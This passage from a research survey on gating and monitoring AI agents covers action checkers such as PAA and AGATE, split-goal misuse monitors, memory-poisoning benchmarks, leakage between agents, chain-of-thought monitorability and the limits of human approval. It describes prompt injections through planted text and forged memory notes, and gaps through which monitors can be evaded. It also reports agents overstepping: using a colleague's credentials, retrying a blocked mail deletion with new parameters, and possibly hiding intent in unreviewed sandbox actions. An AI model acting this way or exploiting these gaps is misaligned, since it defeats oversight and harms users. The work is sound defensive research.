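| Claude Code, tool calls only | 86.9% | 7.0% | 75.4% | 48.1% |
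| Codex, tool calls only | 87.5% | 7.1% | 77.8% | 20.0% |

ARGUS doesn't judge final messages, and the scoring counted every final message as allowed. This explains much of ARGUS's low catch rate in the first two rows. On tool calls alone, PAA's main advantage is that it blocks far fewer acceptable actions.

The choice of model also matters. With GPT-5.5, PAA caught 89% of harmful actions in the Claude Code runs but blocked 22% of acceptable ones. In the Codex runs, it caught 68% of harmful actions and blocked 14% of acceptable ones.

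Liu and colleagues also tried a much simpler rule, which blocked any action that drew on a source an attacker could have influenced. It blocked 84–100% of acceptable actions, because agents need the same files and tool results for normal work. The check therefore has to judge what each source was used for, as well as which sources an action drew on. PAA leaves that judgement of use to a language model.

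When Liu and colleagues replayed the attacked runs, PAA's first block fell on a harmful action in about 88% of them with Claude Sonnet 5, mostly at the earliest opportunity. In normal runs that changed something, PAA interrupted the work 5–7% of the time. It also withheld the finished result in 8–14% of normal runs.

These were replays of recorded runs, so nothing happened after a block. Ray shows that a live agent reacts to being blocked, and that records of runs without a gate may not show what it would try next. In practice, PAA might prevent less harm than the replay suggests, or stop more runs that would otherwise have recovered.

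The choice of attacks also limits the results. Liu and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded, and all of them used planted text. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how common such attacks are, or how PAA would handle a malicious user or an agent's own mistake. No attack targeted PAA itself, although it has to read text that an attacker may have written. The study also didn't test a model that read the whole history and gave a verdict without tracing, so its results don't establish how much of PAA's success comes from the tracing.

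PAA did worst on code review, where it caught between 33% and 78% of harmful actions, depending on the model and agent. It often didn't connect a final message to a compromised report earlier in the record. It also has little evidence to use when false data looks ordinary and nothing else in the record contradicts it.

Some of PAA's false blocks are debatable. In one group of Codex tasks, the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but the agent's installed instructions required it to write one. The benchmark counts writing the file as acceptable because no attacker caused it. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA blocked 31 of the 91 acceptable actions in this group, citing the user's prohibition each time.

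### Keeping the record in code

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, also connect an action to what came before it, but without a language model. One of their examples is a maintenance guide that tells an agent to read a value from a local file and put it in a public internet record. Both steps are routine, but the value is a password for the server. Their gate, AGATE, keeps three records between steps:

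- **Approvals.** An approval covers one exact request in one session. By default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE accepts approvals only from the operator's settings or from the harness's own approval events, so a document can't grant one by claiming that the user has already agreed.
- **Sources.** AGATE stores fingerprints of short pieces of the text that the agent has read, along with the file locations. When data is about to cross a protected boundary, it looks for matches.
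- **Effects.** AGATE groups requests by their target, such as a file or a web address. If the agent repeats a request to the same target, AGATE asks for a new approval, even if the content has changed.

In one test, a forged note in a memory file claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. No tools had been approved in advance, and AGATE denied the refund request. If the operator had broadly approved the refund tool, the forged note would have been unnecessary, and only the source check could have stopped the payment.

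The study's 153 attack records describe how agents behaved under attack, not how many attacks AGATE stopped. Another 252 runs, on 63 scenarios, tested whether the stored events could be used to reconstruct what had happened. The reconstruction matched the live record in all 63 scenarios on both harnesses, which helps investigators but doesn't prevent harm.

The closest thing to a test of prevention covered 12 scenarios with business tools such as refunds and email. The agent made the call the attack aimed for in all 12 scenarios on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record, and in two on DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block. One of those two calls was a legitimate message to the right person. But only OpenCode received an instruction containing the scenario's content, so the difference between the platforms may have little to do with AGATE.

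The other call was a request to delete mail permanently. AGATE denied the agent's first attempt, then allowed a later one with different parameters. A replay of recorded runs can't capture this reaction to blocking. Matching text also creates false alarms. AGATE made eight denials across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five were for legitimate reuse of content, and two came from mistaken matches on file names.

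Zhang and colleagues want a gate to return the same verdict however an attacker divides the harm into steps. They call this *decomposition invariance* and say their experiments don't establish it. Establishing it would require tests that split the same harm in several ways and keep everything else fixed.

### When monitors notice a goal split into innocent parts

In the PAA benchmark, the user is honest and the harm comes from planted text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also covers malicious users who split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Its 582 harmful goals are each split into 3 to 13 requests (median 7).

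A monitor gets full credit only if its first alarm falls within the *harm window*, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful to the tool call that achieves the goal. The table shows results for monitors built on the model Gemma 4, each allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split goals flagged | Flagged within the window | Planted instructions flagged | Flagged within the window |
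|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Full history, judging the overall intent | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit | n/a |
| Full history, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| Quotes selected from the history | 93% | 50% | nearly 100% | 90% |

A monitor that judged the agent's actions with the full history missed 6% of the split goals, compared with 22% for one that read only the current message. But the best monitor raised its first alarm within the window only half the time. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work.

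An early alarm can still prevent the harm if the operator is willing to end the whole run, and a malicious user has little claim to the lost work. The timing scores understate how useful the monitors are to such an operator. They matter more to an operator who wants to refuse one step and let the rest continue, because these monitors often detect a dangerous conversation without identifying the dangerous step.

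Pramod and colleagues found further evidence of this in transcripts where the agent refused at the first harmful point. With most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. The monitors were reacting partly to what the user had asked for, even though the agent hadn't done it.

A single Gemma model wrote the agents' responses and simulated the tools, so the steps may be more uniform than in real work. Language models also labelled where the harm began in the split goals. The timing scores are slightly too high because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the same transcripts they scored. With thresholds set in advance, the Gemma monitors' timing scores on split goals fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

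### Separate sessions, accounts and agents

All these checks work within a record that has already been assembled. *Magnet* (2026) studies harmful projects whose parts an agent completes in separate sessions, so no session contains the whole project. Its detector combines sessions under one user ID, much as Brewer and Nash combine an analyst's programs. It assumes that the user doesn't spread the work over several accounts, which would leave several short histories that may each look harmless.

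Combining sessions can make some attacks harder to detect. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested language models on 26 scenarios, each with an attack spread over several sessions. In six of them, a model that read each session separately raised an alarm, but one that read the sessions together did not, because harmless material diluted the signal. A third approach read only the most surprising sessions. Between them, the three approaches caught 21 of the 26 attacks.

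Some checkers also cannot read long histories in full. In the PAA benchmark, 17% of the Claude Code records and 42% of the Codex records had to be cut short to fit a small model trained to judge agents' actions, and the model performed close to chance. AGATE avoids this by storing fingerprints and counts instead of full text, but it has to discard old entries when its stores fill up, so the record of an attack's first steps may be gone by the time the later steps happen.

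Several gates with separate memories are not equivalent to one gate with a complete memory. Schneider showed that monitors are easy to combine if they only refuse actions, since a run then has to satisfy every monitor's rule. But if no single monitor has enough of the history to detect the harm, adding another with the same gap doesn't help. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) considers checks that may also alter an action or the evidence that another check relies on. If one check approves an email and another then changes its recipient, the email the agent sends is not the one the first check approved.

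### Sequences that look the same until the end

Suppose an employee asks an agent to export the customer list, compress it and send it to an outside accountant. This is routine if the address belongs to the company's accountant, but theft if it belongs to the employee's accomplice. The two runs may differ only in the address, and nothing earlier in the record shows whose it is. As with partial views, the gate lacks information, but here it already has the whole record, so the missing fact has to come from outside the run, for example from a list of approved recipients.

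When the harmful and harmless versions of a task differ only at the last step, the gate has to wait for that step, because blocking the export would also stop the honest employee. Waiting is safe as long as the earlier steps do no damage and the gate controls the last one. In the travel example, refusing the hotel would have kept the trip within budget but left the user with a flight and nowhere to stay.

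Sometimes the user takes the last step. A user can collect three harmless answers from three sessions and combine them on paper, where no check on the agent's actions can block the harm. To prevent it, an overseer would have to refuse one of the answers while it still looked harmless, and would refuse it to honest users too.

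## Should scratchpads, memory writes and messages to subagents count as actions?

An agent's scratchpad, memory notes and messages to subagents usually stay inside the system that runs it. None of them moves money or sends an email, so a gate triggered only by outside effects would not cover them. But each feeds into later steps, and a later step may look legitimate only because nobody examined what went into it.

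### Four ways to write a memory

Of the three, memory writes have the strongest case for counting as actions, because a note outlasts the run and can change what the agent does weeks later. But it is difficult to identify when the agent writes one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which agents write long-term memory.

| Way of writing | What starts it | What determines the content |
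|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A person or a piece of text tells the agent to remember something | The instruction |
| Standing policy | The agent reads something that seems to fit a general rule, such as a rule to save important facts | The model's judgement of what fits |
| Summarising | The record grows too long, or the session ends | The model's summary |
| Turning experience into a skill | The agent completes a new kind of task, recovers from an error or receives a correction | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing |

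A *skill* here is a stored procedure that the agent can follow when a similar task comes up.

Only the explicit instruction looks like an action. It names something to store, so a gate can check who gave the instruction and whether that person had the authority. In the other three cases, the model works out what to store while doing something else, and nobody has requested that particular memory. Summaries are especially awkward to gate because the harness starts one when the agent is running out of context space, and simply refusing it could leave the agent unable to continue.

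In the outage described earlier, the access key could reach memory in any of the four ways. The engineer might ask the agent to remember the fault, or the agent might save the error line under a general rule. A summary at the end of the session might quote the line, and a skill for repairing the service might include the key in one of its steps. An overseer who looked only for instructions to remember something would miss the last three.

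Skills can do more damage than notes because they direct what the agent does. Dash and colleagues warn that some agents refine their own skills and treat every run that finishes without an error as confirmation that the steps are right. A harmful step can therefore become more entrenched with each use.

### How often planted memories take effect

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attempts to plant a memory, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Each attempt put text into something the agent had to process, such as a web page, an email or a file. The researchers then looked for the planted content in the agent's memory. In a separate session, they tested whether the memory affected the agent's response to a related request.

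| Agent | Attempts that stored the memory | Stored memories that later took effect | Attempts that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | About 5% |
| HERMES | 67% | 65% | About 43% |

About half of the attempts stored the memory, averaged over the two agents. The last column is the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged over all types, and it shows how much the agent's design matters. HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads a copy of its memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the model calls a search tool. A gate can check that call, but HERMES has no separate read step to check.

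Defences against prompt injection were poor at detecting these attacks. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested detected 68% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless material. When the planted text resembled ordinary information, with no instruction to store it, that defence detected only 42.5%. Retraining the defences or adapting them to memory attacks helped little. They mostly look for suspicious commands, which a false statement about company policy may not contain.

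Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so other models might do better or worse. For some tasks, including email and web browsing, the test also supplied the planted text directly, with a label marking it as untrusted. Real attacks wouldn't come with such a label, so the test may have made the agents more careful than they would be in real use.

### Checking memory on writing or on use

Dash and colleagues want a check before anything enters memory. At that point, the agent's record usually still shows where the information came from, and rejecting a bad entry once protects every later session. But the danger may not be visible yet. A note that a supplier has changed its bank account looks like a useful fact, and it does no damage unless the agent uses it to pay an invoice in a later session.

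A check that runs when the agent uses a note can take the pending payment into account and be stricter about payments than about searches. It also doesn't interfere with the many notes that never affect anything. Xu and colleagues' memory firewall works this way, but it relies on a provenance label that the harness attached when the agent wrote the note. Without the label, the later check would have no reliable record of where the bank details came from. So even a design that blocks only on use has to process every write.

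Whether to block a write or a later action depends on the kind of harm. A secret, such as an access key, is exposed as soon as it enters a store that other sessions or agents can read, and checks on later actions can stop it only on the routes they cover. This favours blocking the secret before it is written. A false claim does nothing until an agent relies on it, so it may be enough to label the claim when it is written and check it when it is used.

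Skills are a harder case because one skill can shape many later steps, none of which may look wrong on its own. Dash and colleagues found that HERMES saves new skills without any inspection. Having a person approve each new skill would probably take less work than having them approve each note, because an agent is likely to create far fewer skills than notes.

Liu and colleagues' checker reviews lasting changes, including memory writes, and also receives the memory that the agent started with. However, it reviews only messages and tool calls, so if the harness itself stores a summary when the record grows too long, that write seems to go unchecked.

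### Private data in messages between agents

An agent can also spread information within a single run by briefing another agent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data passes between agents this way. The study used 1,000 scenarios written for it, covering healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and collected 4,979 usable runs with five models. In each run, a coordinating agent worked with a second agent.

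A typical scenario contained 29 pieces of sensitive information, but the task needed only three. To book an appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a leak whenever an unneeded item appeared, including in a message from one agent to the other.

| Where the private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
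| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Final output | 27.2% |

In 41.7% of all runs, data leaked in the messages or memory but not in the final output. El Yagoubi and colleagues present this as the share of violations that an audit of final outputs would miss, but that understates their case because the figure also counts runs with no leak in the total. Such an audit would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked anything.

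Messages between agents leaked about as often without an attack (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest attacks (66.3%). The agents seem to have routinely shared too much, passing on the whole context of a task when a few details would have been enough.

Critics can reasonably object to calling this leakage, because the two agents belong to the same system. If a scheduling agent receives a diagnosis and ignores it, no outsider has learned anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge the difference between exposure inside a system and harm. They apply a strict standard of data minimization, drawn from privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, under which even trusted parties should receive only what they need. This standard makes sense for a hospital, particularly if the messages end up in logs that many employees can read, but it is less convincing for two coding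 agents working on the same public project. The 68.8% measures how often unnecessary private data circulated, and that data may have reached someone who could misuse it far less often.

The models also date from 2024, and their leak rates differed widely. Messages leaked in 28% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96% with Mistral Large. Newer work suggests the problem persists. *Loose Lips* (2026) paired seven models with five conversation partners and found that models that completed more of their task also tended to reveal more private information. The Llama models leaked the least but also completed the least, so choosing a model that leaks less may mean accepting a less useful one.

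Checking only the final output doesn't prevent leaks in internal messages. In a smaller set of AgentLeak scenarios without attacks, a filter on the final output cut leaks in that output from 48% to 1%, while internal leaks stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then filtered messages and memory writes in 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the tasks that were no longer completed, the agents had a legitimate need to share data.

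A loss of about five percentage points may be acceptable where the data is medical or financial. But this filter had a list of what the agents could share in each scenario, and a company would have to write such a list for every kind of task. Matching known formats, such as card numbers, wouldn't be enough, because about four-fifths of the leaks were semantic, often private facts that the model had reworded.

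### Checking the handoff or the subagent's actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier checks a subagent twice. It first reviews the brief, which it can refuse, and then reviews the subagent's full history of actions before the subagent returns its result. According to Anthropic, the second check is there because a subagent with an acceptable brief may read planted text along the way and start working for an attacker.

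The second check can't block anything. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness adds a warning to the result and passes both to the agent that started the subagent, which may ignore the warning. But the subagent's tool calls have already gone through auto mode's checks, and the first agent's later calls will too. Discarding the result would also lose the subagent's work over a suspicion that might be wrong.

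Liu and colleagues check the subagent's consequential actions instead of the handoff. Their checker receives the user's original request and one record of all the agents in order, so it can compare the subagent's action with what the user wanted, even if the handoff distorted it.

Auto mode's classifier may not have that context when it monitors a subagent, so it has to catch an unauthorized task when the first agent delegates it. The choice between the two designs depends largely on whether the checker receives a joint record. If it does, waiting for the subagent's actions is reasonable, but otherwise the overseer needs to check the brief. The overseer also needs to check the brief if the subagent belongs to another company, since it may have no control over anything that happens after the handoff.

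Neither design targets the excess data that AgentLeak measured. The subagent in the outage has a legitimate job, so a check on whether the user authorized the task could approve a brief that contains the key. To keep the key out of the subagent's prompt, the harness would have to check the brief's contents, using provenance labels or a filter like AgentLeak's.

### Reading scratchpads without penalizing them

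The case for counting scratchpads as actions is weaker than the case for memory writes or messages to subagents. A model that writes about deleting a database has not deleted it, and a check on the command can still prevent the deletion, so blocking the thought adds little. Overseers do have to decide whether to read the scratchpad and how to respond to what they find.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for reading a model's written reasoning, usually called its "chain of thought". Today's models can do only limited reasoning internally before they produce the next piece of text. For longer reasoning, they have to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a harmful plan that takes a lot of working out should leave traces. Models also often think aloud when they don't need to, although an overseer can rely on this less. In tests,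 models that cheated or followed planted instructions often said so in their reasoning.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested how much this helps. A monitor had to predict something about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a programming task that couldn't be done honestly. They scored monitors by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases left alone)

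Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than those given only tool calls and final answers, and monitors given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. On the scale used, a monitor that flags everything scores 0 and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

The main argument against penalizing suspicious reasoning in a scratchpad during training is that the model may learn to write innocent reasoning while behaving as badly as before. Korbak and colleagues warn that training can also have this effect indirectly, for example if people who rate a model's answers also see its reasoning. They make no recommendation on whether companies should show reasoning to users, because complaints could push a company to train the model to make its reasoning look safe.

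This argument still allows overseers to act on what a scratchpad contains while the agent is in use. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the harness could block the agent's response, or replace it with a safer one, when a monitor raises an alarm. Blocking one action doesn't retrain the model, but it could still create pressure later if the developer trains new models on the runs that passed the monitor.

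Developers have found it difficult to keep reasoning out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward process when Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI investigated a similar mistake of its own and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

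A scratchpad may become less informative even if training doesn't reward or penalize its contents. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with faulty rewards that applied only to their outputs. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit, sometimes by a factor of three, while their reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within it. Across this and two other tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the runs in which the model cheated.

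Guan and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the most advanced models. The two results may be compatible. Yan and Hewitt deliberately rewarded models for writing too many words until most outputs did so. That behaviour takes no planning, so the models didn't need to reason about it in text. Harm that takes several difficult steps should be easier to detect in a scratchpad. But an agent can erase a database with one command, and an overseer shouldn't expect to find a warning in its scratchpad.

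Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model examine the training runs and describe what the reward seemed to favour, then added that description to the training prompts. Models trained this way mentioned the real aim more often in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

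### Gates that don't read the reasoning

Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, which seems to conflict with the finding that monitors do best when they see everything. Part of the explanation is that the classifier and those monitors are meant to catch different problems. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for honest mistakes and for agents that go too far while trying to help, and such agents have no hostile plan that their explanations could reveal.

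Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. A gate that doesn't see the reasoning can still stop a harmful command from a model that hides its intentions, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. A company can run both, as long as the gate doesn't receive the agent's arguments for its own action.

Reasoning is also useful after an incident. To investigate the agents that communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, METR used about 1,300 transcripts that included raw reasoning.

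### When a scratchpad becomes a memory or a message

One drawback of reading scratchpads is that they often contain private data. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented personal profiles and asked whether they should share particular details, such as a person's age when booking a restaurant. They told the models to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning. Eight reasoning models nevertheless wrote real details there in 19–78% of cases, depending on the model, and most used placeholders less than 1% of the time.

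The separation between reasoning and answer was also unreliable, with some reasoning spilling into the answer 5.55% of the time on average. Replacing private details in the reasoning with placeholders before the model answered made its answers reveal slightly less, but lowered its usefulness score by about eight points. Filtering the scratchpad can therefore make the agent less useful, because it removes details the model was using to reason.

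Newer models have the same problem. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested four families of open models told to keep other people's records confidential. In 3–49% of replies, protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference.

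Whether this matters depends on where the reasoning goes next. Otroshi Shahreza also tested a harness that keeps the reasoning for the next turn. He removed the protected record from the prompt, leaving it only in the earlier reasoning, and asked the model what it had found. One small model repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and another in 2 of 22, while the rest almost never did. In those ten conversations, the scratchpad worked as a memory even though the model had not chosen to save anything.

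A scratchpad that serves only the agent's next step needs no separate gate. It becomes a memory when the harness saves it for later and a message when another agent or a person reads it, and it should then go through the corresponding checks. In the outage, the agent may copy the access key into its reasoning as soon as it reads the log. The key spreads no further until a summary carries that reasoning into the next session or the first agent pastes it into the subagent's brief.

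Ordinary logging can have the same effect. In a sample of AgentLeak scenarios, private data appeared in system logs more often than in requests to outside tools (85% versus 74% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet), because the logs recorded the agents' reasoning. When an agent decided against sending a detail to a tool, the log sometimes still recorded it.

Monitoring scratchpads can create privacy risks. A company that sends them to another firm's model shares whatever they contain, and one that stores them for investigators accumulates private data. Otroshi Shahreza recommends treating reasoning as potentially sensitive output. For an overseer, that means limiting who can read the stored scratchpads and deciding when to delete them, even though a later investigation might need them.

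## How much checking can people and classifiers do well?

Widening the action boundary gives a checker more chances to stop harm, but also more harmless actions to examine. If a share *s* of harmful actions reaches the checker and the checker's miss rate is *m*, the share of harmful actions it stops is

s × (1 − m)

A gate that receives 60% of the harmful actions and misses 10% of those stops 54%. Suppose a wider boundary sends it all of them, but the extra load raises its miss rate to 50%. It then stops 50%, slightly fewer than before. Whether this happens in practice depends on how well people and classifiers maintain their accuracy as volume grows.

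### One dangerous command in a session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Approving the command did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed.

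| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of that drop may be a selection effect, since testers who quickly approve everything see more prompts.

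Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have helped very little here. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped six, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw only a few prompts a day might pay more attention than these testers did.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A developer working on a live database would probably be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should make them easier for a classifier to catch. Anthropic doesn't report how often the people or the classifier blocked safe commands, which a checker also has to avoid. Still, both judged the same commands, and the gap between them is far too large to be chance. Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode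 still let 11% of the commands through.

### When bad actions are common

People scored much better in the closest independent counterpart, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

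People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and let 94.1% of the necessary ones through. They had a higher catch rate than in Anthropic's experiment, possibly because more than a third of the actions were bad, each prompt described the action in plain language, and all the decisions together took less than two and a half minutes on average. A developer who sees one dangerous command after 50 routine ones has a harder job.

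In a second group, a model screened the actions first and sent ten of the 18 to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Because the model had flagged all seven, every failure in this group came from a person's approval. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes, though. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

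A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who were asked to approve every action. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

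### What users do with prompts at work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. This difference doesn't measure how alert users are to danger, since they may reject a plan just because they prefer another design.

Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The share of users who had written their own rule allowing shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. Fewer actions can therefore be checked in practice than the product's design suggests.

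The same thing happens with other tools. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of misused files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. Some reports had both problems.

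Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on trust, the importance of the task and time pressure, as well as the action's consequences. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only show that the user is tired. A saved "don't ask again" rule treats repeated approvals as a stable preference.

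### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from accounts that had opted in. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

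Unlike the experiment with testers, these sessions had real consequences, but auto mode was still optional, so users chose their own mode. Anthropic advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, and users may therefore have kept riskier work under manual approval. This would raise the harm rate under manual approval even if both modes protected users equally well.

The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if auto mode were no safer. The figures fit the experiment, but they don't show how much harm auto mode prevented.

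### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference small enough to be chance.

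Respondents were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

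Developers who inspected *diffs* (line-by-line records of what changed) reported reviewing four kinds of action more closely, including destructive commands. Diffs may help by giving reviewers something concrete to examine, or careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

The respondents reported their own habits, and Wu and colleagues don't count every quick approval as a mistake, because approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible. But careful code review can't make up for carelessly approving a command that sends data out or deletes something outside the project, because the finished code may show no trace of either. Only 20% of the respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

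### A classifier's two kinds of error

A classifier doesn't get tired, but its designers have to choose between false blocks and misses. Auto mode does this in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first has flagged and can clear it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real cases of overstepping | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
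|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also clears some actions that the first stage rightly flagged, so misses rise to between 2.5 and just over 3 times their earlier level. Anthropic accepted this because the first stage alone would interrupt ordinary work too often.

Anthropic called the 17% a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The later experiment suggests that few people stay that careful over a long session.

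### How false blocks add up

Even a low false-block rate becomes noticeable over a long run. If the rate is *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* checked calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.4% and *n* = 200, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, the same run would average 17 false blocks.

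The next table applies this to a run of 1,000 tool calls with three boundaries. The narrowest boundary is based on an illustrative sample of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.

| What the classifier checks | Calls checked | Chance of a false block at 0.4% | Average number at 0.4% | Average number at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
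| Only calls that leave the sandbox | 72 | 25% | 0.3 | 6 |
| One call in five | 200 | 55% | 0.8 | 17 |
| Every call | 1,000 | 98% | 4 | 85 |

If the extra calls are as easy to misjudge as the original ones, the average number of false blocks grows in proportion to the number of calls checked. File reads and searches probably look safer than shell commands, so a classifier might wrongly block fewer of them. False blocks also tend to cluster, because one project's unusual but legitimate setup can trigger the same false block repeatedly while other projects have none.

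Widening the boundary can also lower the share of blocks that are correct. Suppose one checked call in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier misses 17% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. Then about one block in six is correct. If the boundary expands to include reads that are mostly harmless, so that only one checked call in 10,000 is harmful, about one block in 50 is correct. A person reviewing all these blocks would soon learn to expect false alarms.

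Harmful calls are probably rare in ordinary work. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions with three models, using simulated users and tool results. They made the agent's own login fail and left a colleague's credentials in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's credentials in one to six of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. These situations were designed to elicit this behavior, so the rate for an average tool call should be much lower.

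The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to proceed. In the OpenAI sample, the reviewing model checked 720 actions and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

In a sample of internal traffic, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections involving malicious code or leaked data. But it does not review actions that stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unseen or write a request that looks harmless.

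### Tests by outside companies

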